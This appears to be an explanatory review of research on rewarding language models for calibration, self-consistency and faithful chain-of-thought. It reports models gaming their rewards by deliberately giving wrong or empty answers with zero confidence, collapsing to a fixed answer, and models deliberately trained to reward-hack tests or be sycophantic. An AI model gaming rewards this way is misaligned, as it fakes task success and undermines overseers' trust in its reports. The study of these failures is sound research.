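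ECE doesn't always reveal the problem. When Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, its ECE there fell from 0.53 to 0.37. It fell because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% while the model's confidence stayed close to 100%. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The AUROC was 0.50 in both cases, so the stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

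### A forecaster that controls the weather

Rewarding the model with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, encourages honest forecasts. Unlike a weather forecaster, however, a language model can influence the outcome it is forecasting. It can make the forecast very easy by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

Let q be the stated confidence and p the true chance that the answer is right. A pure Brier reward pays −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore earns, on average,

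0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21.

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, the highest reward available. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is less than a blank answer earns unless the model is certain.

Adding 1 for a correct answer fixes this. The 70% answer now earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, and an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns p − p(1 − p) = p². Answers that are more likely to be correct therefore always earn more, and even a 10% guess earns 0.01, slightly more than giving up. The model still has an incentive to state its confidence honestly, because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence q.

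Logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can make giving up score higher than answering honestly. It adds ln(q) to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. With the same bonus of 1, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so giving up still scores higher. Doubling the Brier term has the same effect when the chance of being right is below 50%. The table shows the average reward for an honest answer. Giving up with zero confidence earns 0 in every row.

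| Reward | 10% chance | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier only | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + twice Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + log loss | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Training can teach a model to exploit the loophole even if the model never plans to. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If honest attempts at a hard question average −0.12, a single stray "Unknown" with zero confidence scores higher, and training makes such responses more common.

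Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness, which answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and trained it further with the pure Brier reward. Its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect ECE and Brier scores.

They prevented the collapse by applying the calibration reward only to the part of the output where the model discusses and states its confidence, so the reward had no direct influence on the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would have got by stating 62% for every answer, much like the forecaster who says 50% every day.

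### Adding calibration to correctness

Damani and colleagues' main proposal is the sum of correctness and the Brier reward, which they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

They prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being right. They also prove that, among answers whose confidence is stated this way, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

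The proof covers a wider family of rewards, λc − S(q, c), where λ is the bonus for a right answer and S is any proper scoring rule on which lower is better. As p rises, an honest model's expected reward changes at the rate

λ − (S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)).

The difference in brackets is the extra penalty the scoring rule imposes when an answer with stated confidence p is right rather than wrong. This penalty is large at low confidence, because a low p implies that the answer is probably wrong. If the penalty exceeds the bonus, a wrong answer earns more reward than a right one at that confidence.

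For the Brier score, the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. This is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Twice the Brier score would need a bonus of 2. For unrestricted log loss, the extra penalty is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model that states a confidence of 1% loses 4.6 if it is right and only 0.01 if it is wrong. A big enough bonus can make any bounded scoring rule safe, but no fixed bonus can offset the extra penalty from unrestricted log loss at every level of confidence.

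For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text often left the answer uncertain. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

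They compared RLCR with correctness-only training and with an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second 7-billion-weight model learned to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Each HotpotQA test question came with both relevant paragraphs.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
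| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUROC matters as much as the fall in ECE, because it means the model didn't simply learn to state its average accuracy. On the question about the Jerlov Award, the RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence.

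Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis cut its output by more than half, but its ECE was still 0.09. Two other models gave similar results on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.23 instead of 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

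Calibration varied a lot across the six other sets. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, ECE was 0.34 under RLCR, far below the correctness-trained model's 0.88 but still poor for a model that was right only 12% of the time. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR had the worse ECE, at 0.30 against 0.09. The correctness-trained model stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything, and about 90% of its answers on that set happened to be right. The RLCR model was right 91% of the time, so its calibration error there must have been mostly underconfidence. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

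In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate confidence model did equally well on ECE and had a better AUROC. Outside mathematics, average accuracy was slightly lower with RLCR (50.9%) than with correctness-only training (52.5%). Most of that gap came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy was 43.3% with RLCR and 50.0% with correctness-only training.

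In one variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model before RLCR on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the best calibration of all, with an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere, but it lost much more accuracy outside mathematics, falling to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a bad habit the model learned from training on mathematics, and had little to do with the calibration reward.

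### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues report a less favourable result for RLCR. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with each reward, and accuracy on AIME24 was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with correctness alone. But AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. RLCR did better on three of the other four sets of mathematics problems, and its average over all five was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for correctness alone. The programming results are more worrying, because RLCR did worse on all three tests. On one of them, LiveCodeBench v5, accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with correctness alone.

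They explain the loss as a conflict between the two goals during training. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses are right more often. Making correct responses more likely then raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it, so the two goals push the weights in partly opposite directions. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which is about the best possible policy, not how easily training reaches it. A partial conflict also doesn't make a loss inevitable, since the model can learn to state lower confidence in doubtful answers without changing them.

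Ma and colleagues' solution is to reward the stated confidence separately from the reasoning and answer. The reward for the reasoning and answer depends on correctness. The reward for the confidence depends on how close it comes to a target that combines whether this particular answer was right with the share of the model's sampled answers to the same question that were right. Average accuracy on the five mathematics sets was 60.8%, about four points higher than with RLCR, and ECE was slightly lower (0.128 against 0.139). On programming, accuracy matched that of correctness-only training. Separating the rewards also removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers, because the answer itself never earns a calibration reward.

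The confidence reward is also flawed because it uses the absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight and the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The target is then 85% if the answer is right and 35% if it is wrong, so the model minimizes the average distance by always saying 85%. The good results suggest that this bias did little harm in practice, but a squared distance would have avoided it.

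*RL-ARC* (2026), one of the other successors to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keeps a Brier-based reward but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Confidence reward hacking

The arithmetic implies that a badly balanced reward will make models give up on hard questions. Damani and colleagues tested this with log loss. Accuracy fell to zero on an artificial task in which the model had to guess which of five random outcomes would come next. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 59.5%, a little lower than with RLCR, and they saw no sign of the problem. But every question in that test came with both relevant paragraphs, so a tendency to give up only when the evidence was incomplete could easily have gone unnoticed.

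In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this can also happen on realistic questions. The model answers wrongly, or declines to answer, so that a low stated confidence will be accurate. They call this confidence reward hacking.

They describe a reward scheme by two functions of the stated confidence, f(q) for right answers and g(q) for wrong ones. A scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

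- Interpretability: higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- Proper scoring: honest confidence earns the highest expected reward.
- Best effort: if the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

Tan and colleagues prove that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so only two conditions need checking. For a proper scheme, we can check best effort by looking only at the lowest confidence the model can state. An honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), and this difference never decreases as p rises. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it therefore does so at every confidence. RLCR just passes, because both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term makes the scheme fail, because a right answer at zero confidence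 then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

The researchers tested a range of schemes on Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, a smaller model with about 3 billion weights. One of their four datasets was their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows the main schemes and the resulting accuracy on that dataset.

| Scheme | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Hackable? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
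| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | No, but ignores confidence | 42.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | Yes | 0.0% |
| Log loss only | ln(q) | ln(1 − q) | Yes | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log loss | 1 + ln(q) | ln(1 − q) | Yes | 9.5% |
| Correctness + twice Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | Yes | 28.6% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | No | 41.7% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log loss | 1 + 0.19 ln(q) | 0.19 ln(1 − q) | Not at the permitted confidences | 41.9% |
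| Brier–log hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | No | 40.1% |

The version with a small weight on log loss is safe because the model had to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted 0 to 1/202. This caps the penalty for an unexpected right answer, and the weight of 0.19 is just small enough for the bonus to cover it.

Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hardest questions, as the arithmetic predicts. With twice the Brier term, accuracy was 53.0% instead of 62.7% on questions with both relevant paragraphs, a relative fall of 15%. With one paragraph missing, it was 23.2% instead of 42.5%, and with both missing it was 9.6% instead of 21.0%, a relative fall of more than half. Log loss reduced accuracy more in all three cases. The arithmetic predicts this too, because log loss makes giving up the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below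 about 65%, compared with 50% for twice the Brier term.

The hacked models look better if calibration is the only measure. The model trained with correctness and log loss had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 for the RLCR model. Even the AUROC improves under hacking, because answers that were never meant to be right are easy to pick out. Comparing accuracy before and after training doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either. With twice the Brier term, the model's accuracy went from 27.9% before reinforcement learning to 28.6% afterwards. The lost accuracy is apparent only in comparison with the 42.0% that the same model reached when trained for correctness.

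It is hard to predict when a hackable reward will cause trouble. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both log loss and twice the Brier term reduced accuracy to zero even with the correctness bonus. On BigMath, which is easier, log loss lowered accuracy by about four percentage points and twice the Brier term barely lowered it. Accuracy before reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain the difference, because it was 25% on BigMath, slightly lower than on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where both rewards did serious harm. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

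A second model, Qwen 3 (4B), behaved similarly on the questions with missing paragraphs. When both relevant paragraphs were missing, it declined to answer 66% of the time after training with correctness and log loss, and 6% after training for correctness alone. On DeepMath-103K, however, log loss with the bonus gave the highest accuracy of any scheme, 78.7%, while correctness alone gave 45.3%. Tan and colleagues attribute anomalies in that run to many badly formatted outputs, so the run is weak evidence either way.

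Under non-hackable schemes, giving up never earns more reward than trying, but trying may earn only slightly more. A guess with a calibrated confidence of 10% earns an average of 0.1 under correctness alone, 0.01 under RLCR and about 0.005 under the Brier–log hybrid. The small reward for guessing under RLCR probably explains why training barely changed how often Qwen 3 (4B) declined to answer questions with both paragraphs missing. It declined 25% of them after training and about as many before. The hybrid's even smaller reward may also explain why the smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath-103K was only 26.4% under the hybrid, compared with 40.6% under RLCR and 42.4% under correctness alone.

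Developers can also choose which kind of miscalibration to discourage more. Tan and colleagues arrange non-hackable schemes on a spectrum by whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points when the model was rewarded for correctness alone, and by 18 under a scheme that penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence. The excess was 2 points under RLCR, which penalises both equally, and less than 1 under the hybrid, which penalises overconfidence more. The hybrid might suit a medical application in which a confident mistake is worse than an unnecessary referral, as long as the developer checks that the model still attempts hard questions.

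Three of the schemes in the table reward calibration with the same Brier score and differ only in how much they reward a correct answer relative to that score. Accuracy was zero with no bonus for correctness, 28.6% with a bonus half the Brier term's weight, and 41.7% with a bonus equal to that weight, which is almost the same as without any calibration reward. Calibration can therefore be a useful or harmful training target for the same model and questions, depending on what else is rewarded.

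## Training a model to agree with itself

The calibration rewards in the previous section need questions with known answers. Consistency is easier to score because a developer can ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers match, without knowing which answer is right.

Correct answers tend to match because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If a model multiplies the same two long numbers 25 times, every run without a mistake gives the same result, while runs with mistakes tend to give different ones. True statements also never contradict each other, so a model that said only true things would never affirm both a statement and its negation.

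Majority voting relies on this. Suppose each of N answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, and N is odd. The probability that more than half of them are right is

sum over k from (N + 1)/2 to N of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, this approaches 1 as N grows, provided p is above 0.5. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time with 5 answers, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. If the wrong answers scatter widely, the right one can come first with far less than half the votes. But if p = 0.4 and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, a vote of 25 is right only 15% of the time, and adding votes makes it worse.

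Agreement among a model's answers is good evidence that they are true only when wrong answers tend to differ from each other. A model that answers 7 to every question agrees with itself perfectly, and a careful liar can tell a consistent story.

### Searching a model for consistent beliefs

In an early attempt to train for consistency, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues trained a probe and left the language model itself unchanged. They trained the probe without correct answers to find out what a model "knows", even when the model's output is false. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features inside a model would obey.

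They turned each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" statements and all the "No" statements separately, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. The probe then gave each statement a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimised the average over all questions of

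[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term alone by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search.

The probe worked fairly well. Across five models and ten sets of questions, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so the researchers scored the probe under whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

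A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can get a perfect loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If the question has a z, the probe outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0, and if it doesn't, the probe outputs the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero, and the smaller probability is always 0, so the second term is zero too.

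Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem to cover them. It applies to any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into yes and no. Replacing both of the probe's probabilities, p, with 1 − p wherever the two disagree makes the probe sort the questions in the new way. Its score stays exactly the same under a symmetrical version of the loss, which they also used in their experiments.

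The theorems prove that useless probes can score as well as truthful ones, but not that training will find the useless ones. Experiments on film reviews tested whether it does, using DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion weights. Adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest reduced the probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes learned to report Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

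Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search mostly agreed with a standard statistical method that looks for the largest source of variation in the activations and ignores consistency. Much of the original success probably came from comparing pairs of opposite statements, which tends to make truth stand out when nothing else in the prompt stands out more. They expected that adding more logical rules wouldn't fix the problem, because a capable model can also represent other people's beliefs, and those obey the same rules.

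Logical rules help when some of the facts come from outside the model. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning a question-answering model, Macaw-Large, with a loss that penalises answers that break given rules, such as "if it is a bird, it is an animal". Both consistency and factual accuracy improved, including on things not covered in training. When only 5–10% of the facts were available, the method also did better than ordinary fine-tuning at predicting facts that followed from the rules. The rules were true statements about the world, so the training added knowledge as well as consistency.

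### Rewarding the majority answer

In 2025, several teams began rewarding language models for consistency. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for responses that matched this answer and 0 for the others.

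For example, suppose the most common answer is wrong. A model asked how many cuts it takes to divide a log into ten pieces gives the right answer, 9, 40% of the time; the tempting answer, 10, 50% of the time; and something else 10% of the time. Assume it writes enough answers for 10 to win every vote, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5.

| Rounds of training | Says 9, majority reward | Says 10, majority reward | Says 9, if trained on the true answer |
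|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 32% | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 9% | 88% | 84% |
| 10 | 1% | 98% | 97% |

The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.98 as accuracy falls almost to zero. Before training, a user could have seen from the split between 9 and 10 that the model was unsure. Afterwards they can't, because training has removed the disagreement without correcting the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general proof that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

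Average accuracy can still go up. If two of ten questions are like the log question and the model answers each of the other eight correctly 60% of the time, its average accuracy starts at 56%. Once it always gives its most common answer to each question, it gets those eight right, and its accuracy rises to 80%.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

In practice, the early gains were at least as large as this arithmetic suggests. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion weights, on three collections of problems and tested it on others. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the collections, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

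If training on a question changed only the model's answer to that question, accuracy could never rise above the share of questions on which the majority was right at the start. But an earlier experiment with the same reward exceeded that limit. The majority of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of 500 mathematics problems before training and on 85.2% afterwards. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this to the model using the same weights for every question. In the models they measured, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest.

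The effect of the wrong votes therefore depends on whether they push the weights in a common direction. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times the size of one, but in unrelated directions they add up to only about ten times. Correct votes share a direction because they reward the same sound reasoning on many problems, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated mistakes. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions that Wilson and colleagues analysed, but the update as a whole still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

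They then corrupted the true labels and compared the resulting update with the one from clean labels, using a cosine that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. When they instead marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, at the same rate, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% of the labels this way, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly in the wrong direction. The log question is therefore most dangerous if the model makes the same off-by-one mistake on many other questions.

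The argument is convincing for a single update, but small differences build up over a training run. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from training on true answers. Most of the gain in single-answer accuracy came from giving the most common answer more often, as in the ten-question example, though the model also learned to solve some problems on which its majority had been wrong.

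### Collapse

Longer training can make accuracy collapse. On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 hard problems, Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after about 400 to 600 steps and then fall sharply. The reward jumped at the same time, as did the KL divergence from the original model, despite a small KL penalty. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few meaningless words and a final answer of 1. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

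Answering "1" to every question maximizes the reward. If honest attempts agree with the majority 60% of the time, they earn 0.6 on average, while "1" earns 1 every time. The gap is bigger on harder problems, where honest attempts agree less often, which fits with the collapse coming earlier on DAPO than on easier collections. Wrong votes also stop cancelling out, because answering "1" is rewarded on every question, which pushes the weights the same way each time.

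*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar case in which the model wrote out correct reasoning and then gave 0 as its final answer. As a remedy, it proposes comparing the model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version. That makes agreement harder to fake, although a model that always answers 0 would still pass.

Other rewards use the model's certainty instead of a vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced the best known, called Intuitor. For each word fragment the model writes, it computes

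sum over all fragments j in the vocabulary of (1/V) × log((1/V) / p(j)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and p(j) is the probability the model gives to fragment j. The reward is the average over the whole answer. It is zero if the model considers every fragment equally likely, and it grows as the model rules fragments out. With a vocabulary of two words, probabilities of 99% and 1% score about 1.6, whichever of the words is right. *No Free Lunch* (2025) groups this with several related rewards, which all push the model towards putting nearly all its probability on one output. Unlike the calibration rewards, they never compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

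Certainty rewards can also help at first, but they seem more fragile than votes. Wilson and colleagues found that a version of Intuitor adjusted for answer length pointed in almost the same direction as true labels in Qwen models (cosines of 0.94 to 0.97), but less so in two Llama models (0.76 to 0.79). *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared both kinds of reward in longer runs. Only one of the models tested, a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under majority voting, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for certainty. In the *Co-rewarding* experiments, a model rewarded for low entropy, another measure of certainty, eventually repeated a few word fragments until it ran out of space. A newer proposal, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), uses certainty only to compare answers and applies it selectively.

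Simple precautions help a lot. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers and used them to decide when to stop training, which preserved nearly all of the peak accuracy. Training only on the easiest third of the problems avoided collapse for three passes through the data, and they could identify those problems without true answers by how often the model agreed with itself. Training on just the 30 problems of a competition didn't cause collapse either, probably because the model soon settled on an answer to each and had nothing more to gain. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also concludes that small datasets prevent collapse.

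Another option is to take the original model's majority answers once and use them as fixed labels. The model then cannot change the labels by changing its own answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that this stabilised training and worked about as well as taking a new vote each time. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels soon became much less useful than fresh ones, even though they were nearly as accurate. Training on fixed labels may be slower but safer.

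### Consistency training on misaligned models

Developers can check whether consistency training improved a model's mathematics because mathematics has right answers. Its effects on the model's other habits are harder to judge. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a UK AI Security Institute study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Africa and Mani (2026) tested these effects on 108 models that they had deliberately given a fault.

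Each model learned one of four faults. Some learned reward hacking from examples of gaming a test, such as writing code that only handles the test cases. Others learned to give risky financial advice, which can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. A third group learned the false shortcut that restaurant reviews mentioning the ambiance are positive. The last group learned sycophancy from about 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. After this training, these models often confirmed wrong answers too. Before consistency training, the average rates of the faults were 76% for reward hacking, 18% for emergent misalignment, 40% for the shortcut and 78% for sycophancy.

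Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model produced new answers by a procedure meant to favour consistency, and they fine-tuned it on those answers. In the other two, they trained the model to respond the same way to paired prompts, one plain and one with a cue that encourages the fault. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion weights.

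| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | False shortcut | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer the model finds likeliest, out of three | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Generate answers in three ways, let a ranking model choose | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep answers that match across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Revise a first draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
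| Add the model's own score to its answer | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Match outputs on paired prompts | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Match activations on paired prompts | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control: one answer per prompt, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Results varied a lot between runs, so the direction of change is more reliable than its size. Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Use of the shortcut fell in half of the runs, as expected by chance, and sycophancy fell in only 25%.

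The two paired-prompt methods had by far the largest effects, but they also seem to have damaged the models. Average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 26% and 28% after these methods, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average after the other five methods was about 52%. Some of the models may have stopped cheating because they had become incapable of most tasks.

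Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to how stable each fault is. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is a simple habit that takes much the same form everywhere, so a search for consistent answers preserves it. Reward hacking takes many forms, from guessing the test cases to repeating a question to raise a count, so the search tends to lose it. They compared the answers that a small and a large Llama model produced during consistency training, and found that these differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to varied prompts.

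The control suggests that consistency itself accounts for only part of the improvement. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers, one per prompt, reduced reward hacking more than three of the seven methods did. Africa and Mani also proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers spreads a fault if the fault is more common among high-scoring answers, and reduces it if it is less common among them. But when they measured this, the fault was usually about equally common at all scores. They concluded that the main cause was the shift in the kind of text the models trained on.

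Sycophancy is different, because the control barely changed it and most of the selection and revision methods increased it. Africa and Mani therefore attribute the increase to selection and revision. This is plausible, but only one of the methods was clearly worse than the control in a direct comparison, and it isn't obvious why selection would matter if sycophancy is about equally common at all scores. The increase does seem to be real, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs when a separate reward model chose the answers.

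Earlier experiments had found that training on paired prompts *reduces* sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that those experiments started with ordinary models, which usually answered the plain prompts honestly, so matching the answers to the two prompts spread the honest behaviour. Their own models were often sycophantic on the plain prompts too. The starting model also mattered for the other methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, the five answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base version but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned version.

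The effects may also depend on the size of the model. In ten runs with 70-billion-weight versions of Llama, emergent misalignment fell every time, by an average of 22 points, but reward hacking rose every time, by an average of 23. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make cheating as stable as sycophancy. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected reward hacking to fall, though ten runs are too few to be sure that size explains the difference.

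## Training reasoning to score as faithful

Developers read a model's chain of thought to find out why it gave an answer, which only works if the reasoning is faithful to the process that produced that answer. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly in a model with billions of weights, so researchers measure signatures of it instead, and some have started to train models on those signatures.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

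Contextual measures change the model's input or its written reasoning and check what happens to the answer. One common test adds a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the cue changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the cue.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used four contextual measures that alter the reasoning:

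- Early answering cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer.
- Filler token replaces the reasoning with dots.
- Adding mistake replaces a word in one step with its opposite and lets the model write the rest.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part of the reasoning and lets the model write the rest.

Each score is the probability of the original answer before the change minus its probability afterwards. If the probability falls from 90% to 30%, the score is 0.6. On the first three measures, a large fall suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning, so a higher score is better. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the answer shouldn't change and the best score is zero.

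A fifth contextual measure, CC-SHAP, works without editing the text. It estimates how much each part of the question contributed to the answer and how much to the reasoning, then computes the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, which is high when the same parts of the question drove both.

Parametric measures change the model's weights. For each reasoning step, researchers train a temporary copy of the model to forget what the step expresses, by making the step's content words less probable. A KL penalty keeps the copy's other predictions roughly unchanged. They then ask the copy the original question. The score is the fraction of steps for which this changes the answer. This tests the model's stored knowledge more directly, but it misses anything that influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

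The same reasoning can pass one measure and fail another. When asked how we can see that fur colour is inherited, Qwen2.5-7B first wrote that parents pass fur colour on to their young, then went through the options and picked the kittens that look like their parents. Cutting this reasoning short didn't change the probability of the answer, so its early answering score was 0.00. But reasoning scores well on the paraphrasing measure when rewording it leaves that probability unchanged. A model that ignored its reasoning altogether would therefore get a perfect score for paraphrasing and zero for the other three measures.

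After training, the model discussed the options before committing to an answer, and the early answering score for this question rose to 0.96. Sun and colleagues classify the original reasoning as a justification of an answer the model had already chosen. But the model may have relied on its opening statement, which remained when the reasoning was cut short. In that case, the score could have risen only because the decisive point now came later.

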